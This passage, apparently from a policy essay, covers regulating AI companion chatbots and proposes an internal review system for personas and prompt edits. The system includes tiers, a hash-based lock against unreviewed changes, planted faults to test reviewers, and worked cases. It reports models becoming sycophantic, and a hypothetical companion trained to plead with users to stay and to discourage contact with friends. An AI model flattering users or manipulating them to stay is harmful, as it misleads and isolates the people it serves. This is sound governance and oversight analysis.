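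The court orders the state sought next could matter more than the money. Attorney General Raúl Torrez asked for them at a second trial, before a judge without a jury, due to begin on 4 May. They included age checks, an end to encrypted messages for minors and a limit of 90 hours' use a month. He also wanted the court to appoint a child safety monitor for at least five years, at Meta's expense. Meta called the demands technically impractical and said it might withdraw Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp from New Mexico.

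None of the orders Gioino lists is about chatbots, but the monitor would have powers that no reviewer described so far has had. The monitor could investigate Meta's internal systems, take confidential reports from employees and publish findings regularly. In 2024, by contrast, Meta's safety staff could only complain to one another about the parental controls they had lost.

### The FTC and the states

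In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they develop and approve characters for companion chatbots, and how they test the chatbots for harm before and after release. A company with no review process would have had trouble answering. But the orders were for a study and did not accuse any company of wrongdoing.

The FTC's later investigation could have more serious consequences. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It was reportedly asking about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, but it is unclear whether the investigation covers personas.

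Congress has not agreed on a law, and states have been acting in its place. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, chatbots are one of the two areas on which states have concentrated. New York and California were early to regulate companion chatbots.

| State law | In force from | Main duties | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's law on AI companions | 5 November 2025 | Have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts; remind users at the start, and every three hours in a long conversation, that they are not talking to a person | The attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day |
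| California's Senate Bill 243 | 1 January 2026 | Tell users it is an AI if they could reasonably think otherwise; publish a suicide procedure; for known minors, suggest a break every three hours and guard against sexually explicit images; report to the state each year from July 2027 | People harmed by a violation, who can claim at least $1,000 each time |

Outsiders can easily check most of these duties, but neither law requires anyone to read or test a character before release. A companion could announce every three hours that it is not human and still tell the user between announcements that everyone else is against him. The laws do give companies one practical reason to review prompt edits, since a careless edit could stop the suicide procedure from working.

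### What the White House Accord covers

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers of checks on the most advanced models: internal controls, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an outside auditor who does the same, and an independent committee of the board that hears from all of them. The committee would give reviewers someone outside the product line to hear their findings, which the broadcasters' offices and Meta's safety staff mostly lacked.

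The accord originally had no dates. The companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Part of the accord | What each company has agreed to do | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Set up a group of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
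| Outside auditor | Engage one | End of December 2026 |
| Technical safety controls | Publish a plan and timetable, then put minimum standards into effect | End of December 2026 for the plan; end of January 2027 for the standards |
| Board review | Try to have independent directors meet and check whether the company is complying | End of January 2027 |

The accord almost certainly doesn't cover persona design. The risks it names are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems. It also asks companies to monitor "alignment", which broadly means whether a model behaves as its makers intend, and a company could reasonably count flattery as part of that. But the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* ties alignment to "critical areas" and to keeping models out of systems they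 should not enter. A company could meet every deadline and still release something like the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

The accord carries no penalties for a company that misses a date (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*), and Trump called it "morally binding". The auditors have no deadline, and the board meeting is only an aim. The FTC could in theory treat a broken public promise as deception. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the task force that agreed the dates, so he would be well informed about any breach but would have to act against his own task force's partners.

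Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. Tom Wheeler, a former FCC chairman, objects that it lets the companies define the scope of their own oversight (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*). His objection is especially strong for personas, because the companies can leave them out of that scope without breaking any promise. Broadcasters also complied with the Television Code mostly without formal punishment, but they held licences that they could lose.

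AI companies could go further and agree on common rules for personas. This would help with Taylor's problem, since a company that makes its chatbot less flattering may lose users to one that does not. Antitrust law is the obvious obstacle. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that companies have asked for exemptions to let them agree to limit AI development, and that Ferguson doubts their sincerity. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies already have more room for joint safety work than this debate suggests.

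The broadcasters' case gives a rough idea of where that room might be. A joint promise not to offer romantic companions to children would resemble the Code's programme standards, which the Justice Department's suit did not challenge. A joint limit on how long anyone may chat would look more like the rules on advertising time, which the suit did challenge.

### When the pressure is about opinions

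Wiley wanted to protect children, and many parents agreed with him. But his method would have worked just as well for a worse purpose. The standards offices made the method easier to use, because his staff could reach most of American television through three sets of meetings. When a citizens' group asked to observe the negotiations, he refused.

An official would find it even easier to influence a chatbot's persona than a network's programming. CBS had to rearrange its schedule to satisfy the FCC, and viewers could see that *All in the Family* had moved. An AI company can change a chatbot's answers on a subject in an afternoon by editing its system prompt, and most users would never know, so a mild threat may be enough to make it comply.

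In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta explain why chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism, and suggested that the rankings might break consumer protection law. New Mexico used the same kind of law against Meta over child safety, so the legal power that makes companies take child safety seriously can also make them nervous about the opinions their chatbots express.

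The 1976 judgment no longer has legal force, but its distinction between open rules and private threats is still useful. California's duties are in a published statute that anybody can read and challenge in court. They mostly concern what a company must disclose and how it handles a crisis, and they don't regulate the chatbot's opinions. The accord doesn't threaten speech as long as it deals with hacking and weapons. But it came out of private talks between executives and a president whose decisions affect their businesses, and the word "alignment" is vague enough that a later official could broaden its meaning.

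The Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech on the government's behalf. That ruling protects an AI company only if somebody is willing to sue, and courts have not settled how far a chatbot's answers count as speech. Writers and producers, rather than the networks, sued Wiley in 1975, because they were independent of the networks and their work had been moved or cut. The people who write an AI persona are employees of the company that would be yielding to officials, and its users may not know that anything has changed.

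## A design for reviewing personas and prompt edits

Neither the White House Accord nor the companion laws of New York and California require an AI company to have anyone read a persona before releasing it, so a company that wants a reviewer has to design the job itself. Researchers have published proposals for parts of the job, mostly to address other risks, and the cases in broadcasting and AI suggest most of the rest.

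### The published proposals

An internal audit office checks whether its company's controls work and reports to the board. Banks and listed companies generally have one. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) consider how the makers of the most capable models could set one up in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. They focus on catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, but most of the choices they discuss would arise in any audit.

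An auditor could examine the model, the systems around it (access controls, logs, incident response) or the way the company makes decisions, including who may override an objection. Gomez and colleagues rate audits of decision-making as the cheapest and least disruptive. They also think the findings stay accurate longest, because lines of authority change more slowly than models do. But good paperwork can mislead auditors who examine decision-making. Equifax, the credit-reporting company, had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach but still left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

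For staffing, they think the most flexible arrangement is an in-house head of audit who can bring in outside specialists. Outsiders may not trust a wholly internal team, and a wholly external team would require the company to share its secrets more widely.

For *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) collected 1,309 system prompts from companies' own publications and popular public collections. Most were for narrow chatbots, such as a German tutor for beginners. The researchers sorted the instructions into seven topics and showed examples to 109 people, 89 percent of whom wanted some visibility into the prompts in at least some situations. While 79 percent wanted some influence over the prompts, only 8 percent wanted to edit them freely. Participants were least comfortable with instructions that give the AI a role or identity, which is the part of a prompt closest to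 a persona.

Survey participants give up nothing by saying yes to more information, and the sample was small and English-speaking. Their preference for limited control is more informative, because they could have asked for full control.

Neumann and colleagues recommend that companies keep a log of every prompt change, recording what changed, who wrote and approved it, why, what effect they expected and how to reverse it. If a change would substantially alter behaviour, the company would also assess which groups it affects most. They point out that Anthropic's published prompts for Claude at first permitted some sexual or violent creative writing, but within months ruled out graphic material. The proposed log would show who made that decision and why.

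Few AI companies have promised to audit themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the documents in which twelve AI companies describe how they will manage catastrophic risk. On internal audit, seven companies scored zero, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. Microsoft scored highest with 50 percent, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25 percent, and Google DeepMind and xAI each scored 10 percent.

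These scores measure written promises, so a company that has a good audit team but never mentions it would also get zero. Still, Stelling and colleagues found that a company that copied its peers' best governance commitments would score 75 percent, compared with a median of 20 percent. They suggest that companies may simply not have adopted practices that banks and airlines have had for decades.

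### Audit and review

An audit could not have stopped the GPT-4o update, because auditors don't decide on releases. A reviewer looks at one item, such as a new line in a prompt, and decides whether it may go out. An auditor looks at the process afterwards and checks whether staff submitted every edit and ran the tests, and whether anyone released something a reviewer had refused. Auditors also work more slowly. Gomez and colleagues give six to eight weeks for a rapid audit, whereas a prompt edit can reach users in minutes.

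The networks did a lot of review but very little auditing. An auditor could have compared a sample of script notes with the finished episodes and told the violence commission's staff whether producers had followed the notes.

A company needs both approval and auditing, and different people should do them, because an auditor who had approved an edit would later be checking their own decision. The reviewers also need some independence from the product's executives, who should not be able to dismiss the head of the review team or cut its budget.

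### What staff would submit

The decision log, standard test set, technical lock, planted faults and appeals in the design below come from published proposals. The tiers, signed override, expiry dates and emergency route are inferences from the cases. Every number is a starting point that a company would have to adjust.

Staff would submit for review anything that changes what the model receives or how it has learned to answer, including prompt text, presets, memory settings, tools, reward signals, a switch to another model, and the code that assembles the prompt. A rule covering only prompts would have missed both the July 2025 change to Grok and the reward signal behind OpenAI's goblins.

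Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, describe a similar gap in AI governance generally. Most obligations apply to the trained model, while many changes happen in prompts, filters and the code that chooses which model answers. They examined nine companies that sell access to models, and none published enough for an outsider to confirm that customers were getting the model described in its safety documents. Rules often require action after a "material" change without defining the word. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for disclosure or new tests: changes in what the system can do, drift in how it behaves, and changes to its components.

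### Three tiers

The length of an edit doesn't reliably predict its effect, as Anthropic learned from its 25-word limit, so the tiers depend on how a change is likely to affect users.

| Tier | What belongs in it | Tests | Decision | Approval lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine edit | Dates, facts, formatting, bug fixes | Standard test set on the old and new versions | One reviewer, within 4 working hours | 12 months |
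| Change of manner | Tone, warmth, humour, length of answers, default presets, use of memory | The standard set, plus questions from users who are sad or mistaken, and spot checks by two testers | Two reviewers, within 3 working days | 6 months |
| Change of relationship | New personas, romance, anything aimed at minors, imitations of real people, new reward signals for personality | All of the above, plus long conversations that reviewers read from start to finish, and a limited trial | Three reviewers and two outside experts, within 20 working days | 3 months at first |

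The person who writes the edit would propose a tier, but a reviewer would assign it, choosing the higher tier if in doubt. A default should get a higher tier than an optional setting. When Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, most users kept the new default even after the company made the setting easier to find.

The standard test set follows *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026), which recommends a frozen collection of important cases and past failures. The company reruns the set whenever the model or the prompt template changes and compares the answers with earlier ones. A model seldom gives the same answer twice, so the company should first run the old version more than once to see how much its answers vary by chance. If the new version differs by clearly more than that, say by five percentage points, the edit moves up a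 tier, however its author classified it. This rule is a simple form of Abraham and Bucknall's drift trigger.

An approval would expire on a set date or when the company changed the underlying model, whichever came first. To renew it, staff would rerun the tests, and a reviewer would need to look at the results only if they had changed.

### The lock

xAI already required review for prompt changes when someone got round the requirement in May 2025. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a proposal for overseeing AI agents, describes a lock that makes this harder. The company keeps approved prompts in a registry with a hash of each one, which is a short code that changes if anybody alters even a single character. Every time the agent runs, software computes the hash of the prompt in use and compares it with the registered one. If they differ, the software raises an alert and suspends the agent until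 somebody has reviewed the change.

A consumer chatbot would need a slightly different lock. Suspending the chatbot would cut off millions of people, so the software should return it to the last approved version. The software should also check the complete text that reaches the model, because Grok's retired instructions came from code upstream of the chatbot. Some of that text, such as the date and the notes on each user, has to vary, so the registry would hold the fixed passages and mark where the variable parts may go. The software would reject any other passage.

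The lock would take engineers' time to build and maintain, and a bug in it could undo a good change for everyone. Anyone with enough access could still switch it off, so switching it off should require two people and leave a record for the auditors. Because the lock compares only text, it can confirm that users are getting the approved words but not that the words have the effect the reviewer expected.

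### Reasons, overrides and follow-up

Reviewers would write a few sentences explaining each decision, both for the log that Neumann and colleagues recommend and for later reviewers, who can apply the reasoning to cases that only partly resemble the original. Meta's worked examples did not help its contractors with such cases.

An executive could still override a refusal by signing a page that states the reviewer's objection, the executive's reason for going ahead, and the date the override ends. Writing the page would take perhaps an hour, and a board committee would receive it within five working days. Some companies have such a committee for catastrophic risks. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scores of 90 percent for theirs, and OpenAI's board can reverse a decision by management. But OpenAI's framework also lets its leaders decide without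 the internal group that advises them on safety, so the company would have to extend the board's role to personas and ensure the board hears about each override. The arrangement fails if the board never reads the pages, or if executives make their wishes known so early that no reviewer refuses.

After approval, a change would go first to a small share of users and stay there for what Anthropic calls a soak period, to give faults time to appear. Staff would keep running the tests and comparing the results with those from the last version that a person had fully reviewed. The company would also need an address for complaints from non-users whom the product may imitate, as Muse imitated Vanniall.

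### A warmer assistant

Suppose a company wants to add this line to its assistant's prompt: "Be warm and encouraging, especially when the user seems low." Research suggests what the company should test.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, rewrote chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer, aiming to keep the content the same, and trained five models on the results. On questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine, the warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was 11.9 points when users said they were sad and 11 points when they stated a false belief. Scores on two standard tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly moved, except in the smallest model, so a company that relied on such tests would have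 missed the problem. Training in a cold, concise style did not do similar damage, so the warmth was probably responsible.

A prompt edit usually has a weaker effect than training. In their preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the same three researchers also instructed two of the models to be warm, without extra training. The effects were smaller and less consistent, but when users stated false beliefs, errors still rose by up to 14 points in one model and 12 in the other.

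The hypothetical edit arrives on Monday at 10 a.m., and its author has marked it as routine. By noon a reviewer has reclassified it as a "change of manner", because it affects how the assistant treats unhappy people and will apply to everyone by default. That night the company tests both versions of the assistant on 3,000 questions with known answers. It asks each question in three forms: on its own, with the user stating a mistaken belief, and with the user stating that belief and expressing sadness.

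The reviewers will approve the edit only if they can be fairly sure that the error rate has risen by less than 3 percentage points in every form. Both versions answer the same questions, so if about one answer in ten switches between right and wrong by chance, the margin of error is about 1.1 points either way. The measured rise must therefore be below 1.9 points.

| Form of the question | Errors with old prompt | Errors with first wording | Errors with second wording |
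|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 12.0% | 12.5% | 12.1% |
| User states a false belief | 21.0% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| User is sad and states a false belief | 24.0% | 32.8% | 25.5% |

On Tuesday the product manager says that paid testers preferred the new version by 58 percent to 42. The reviewers accept this as evidence that people like the tone. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a study in *Science* in which participants preferred flattering chatbots even when the advice was bad. The testers' ratings therefore can't offset the errors.

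At 4 p.m. the reviewers refuse the first wording. They accept the warmth but ask the author to keep it out of corrections, much as ABC's editor allowed a strangling but not a close-up of it. On Wednesday the author submits a new version: "Acknowledge the user's feelings briefly, then correct mistakes as plainly as you would for anyone." It passes overnight. Two testers find it slightly stiff but honest, and the reviewers approve it on Thursday at 10 a.m. The edit takes three working days and 18 hours of staff time.

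The approved line goes to 1 percent of users for two days, then to 10 percent for a week, then to everyone. Seven weeks later the company switches to a new model, which ends the approval. The tests run again that night, with and without the line. On the new model, the line raises errors by 4.1 points for users who are sad and mistaken, so the software leaves it out until somebody rewrites it.

Questions with known answers can't show whether the assistant will praise a foolish plan to quit a job, so the spot checks have to cover that. Two testers might still miss it.

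### A romantic companion for adults

The same company then proposes Rowan, a romantic companion for adults that remembers its users and messages them unprompted. This is plainly a change of relationship. The submission includes the prompt, the memory rules, the age check, the reward signals and the reasons for wanting the product.

The panel has three reviewers, a psychologist and a child-safety specialist, and it needs four votes to approve anything. It can also refuse the whole product, a power that CBS's editors lacked with *The Wild Wild West*. Without that power, the panel could only adjust Rowan's manner.

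| Test | Limit | First result |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers, with their parents' consent, try to pass the age check without seeing the product | None of 300 gets through | 11 got through |
| Simulated users mention mid-conversation that they are under 18 | Romance continues in none of 3,000 conversations | It continued in 2 |
| Testers ask Rowan to play a real person, sometimes under a "fictional" name | It agrees in none of 300 conversations | It agreed in 41 |
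| Testers say they are leaving to see friends | It discourages them in at most 3 of 300 conversations | It did so in 27 |

The panel rejects Rowan on the fifteenth working day, after about 400 hours of work, and attaches a note on each failed test. The team replaces the age check with one that requires an identity document, and bars Rowan from playing any recognisable living person under any name. It also finds that a reward for longer conversations taught the model to plead with people to stay, and retrains the model without that reward. Seven weeks later, Rowan passes every test. The panel approves a 90-day trial with 20,000 adults who agree to let staff read samples of their conversations.

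The head of product wants a 30-day trial because a competitor has just launched something similar. The panel refuses, and she signs an override. The board committee lets the override stand but will not raise the limit of 20,000 users.

On day 30, reviewers find that Rowan discouraged contact with other people in 0.9 percent of a general sample of conversations, which is within the limit. Among users who talk to it for more than two hours a day, the figure is 4 percent. The panel refuses general release. The company stops Rowan from sending unprompted messages to heavy users and extends the trial by 60 days. The head of product could override this decision too, but she would have to sign a page that includes the 4 percent figure.

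Some of the evidence for Rowan would remain weak even after all this. If none of 300 teenagers gets past the age check, the true rate could still be about 1 percent, or 10,000 out of every million who try. The document check makes adults hand over identity papers to use a sexual product, and a leak would be very damaging. The people who let staff read their conversations may be less attached to Rowan than those who refuse. Ninety days is too short to show how several years with such a companion would affect someone.

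### The cost in staff and time

Suppose the company submits 1,000 changes a year: 900 routine edits that take an hour each to review, 90 changes of manner that take 18 hours each, and 10 changes of relationship that take 400 hours each. Reviewing them all would take 6,520 hours, or roughly four people working full time. With staff to build tests, maintain the lock and handle emergencies, the office might need about a dozen people, a third as many as NBC's department had in 1968.

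Delay would probably cost the company more than the reviewers' salaries would. Rowan reaches its trial about ten weeks after the team first submits it, and a competitor without reviewers could use that time to win customers.

### Urgent fixes

Companies sometimes have to change a prompt immediately. OpenAI did so late on a Sunday night to reduce GPT-4o's flattery, and a three-day wait would have made the harm worse.

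In an emergency, an engineer and the reviewer on call could release an edit together, with a full review within 24 hours. They could restore an approved version, delete text or add a prohibition, but not give the persona a new trait. If nobody reviews the edit in time, the software should keep alerting a named executive but leave the edit in place, because removing it automatically could bring back the original fault.

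The later review matters because people under pressure change their minds. Neumann and colleagues show that xAI deleted the line about politically incorrect claims from a Grok prompt on 9 July 2025, then on 12 July added one that allowed politically incorrect answers if they were well substantiated. xAI made more changes on 15 July. Someone should have had to record the reason for each edit, even though each may have had a good one.

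The company would have to pay reviewers to be on call at night and at weekends. Product teams might also start calling ordinary edits emergencies to avoid the wait. The auditors should count the edits labeled as emergencies and ask questions if they exceed, say, 5 percent of all edits.

### Review as a formality

A reviewer who approves 900 harmless edits a year may stop reading them closely. The office can't detect this from the approval rate, because the rate would also be high if reviewers were careful.

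Auditors could test the reviewers by planting edits with known faults among the real ones. Software developers already test programs in a similar way. *EIO-Agents* (2026), a specification for evaluating AI agents, includes a self-test that inserts 31 defects into a valid record and requires the checking program to catch them all. Auditors could also test reviewers on past failures. After a bug made Claude Code forgetful, Anthropic gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer again. Given enough of the surrounding code, Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

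Reviewers will miss some faults, so the company needs to measure their catch rate. If auditors plant 20 faults in a quarter and the reviewers catch 16, the measured rate is 80 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 58 to 92 percent. If they catch 64 of 80 over a year, the range narrows to about 70 to 87 percent. The faults should vary in difficulty, from a retired instruction buried in a long file to a friendly sentence that softens corrections. The lock would block every planted edit, even one a reviewer had approved.

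80 faults would take auditors 40 working days a year, at half a day each. Reviewers may resent the exercise or learn to recognise the auditors' style. Planted faults measure only how well reviewers catch faults that somebody has already thought of, and OpenAI's evaluations had the same limit in April 2025. A high catch rate is therefore good evidence that reviewers are reading the submissions, but weaker evidence that they would notice something new.

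### Blandness and taste

Reviewers who can reject personas and prompt edits could make every persona polite, cautious and alike, or could impose their own taste. Stockton Helffrich's sympathies shaped what NBC broadcast, for better and worse.

The office should publish how many changes it refuses and why, and auditors should compare its decisions on similar personas. The figures would show whether reviewers ask for changes to most gay romantic companions but few straight ones. With only ten changes of relationship a year, though, that pattern could take years to emerge. Auditors would see it sooner if they counted individual notes instead of refusals.

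Anyone whose change the office refuses could appeal to a panel of two reviewers who took no part in the decision and one person from outside the company. The panel would answer in writing within five working days. *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (2026) proposes similar rules for public bodies' prompts, covering vetoes, quarantine and appeals, with a log of how each dispute ended. Each appeal might take 15 or 20 hours of staff time. Product teams will appeal far more often than users, who rarely learn what the office refused, so over time appeals may push decisions in the product teams' favour. Publishing a summary of important refusals would give users and advocacy groups a chance to object, though as with the networks, the best-organised groups would probably have the most influence.

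A company can also avoid some disputes about taste by letting users choose among several approved styles. This fits the preference for limited control that Neumann and colleagues found. But each option needs its own tests, and an optional style can spread to people who never chose it, as the Nerdy preset did.

These counts would leave out ideas that designers drop because they expect a refusal. The producer Worthington Miner blamed the networks' rules for that kind of caution. The auditors could ask designers once a year, anonymously, what they had decided not to submit. The survey would be cheap, but some designers would blame the reviewers for ideas they would have abandoned anyway.
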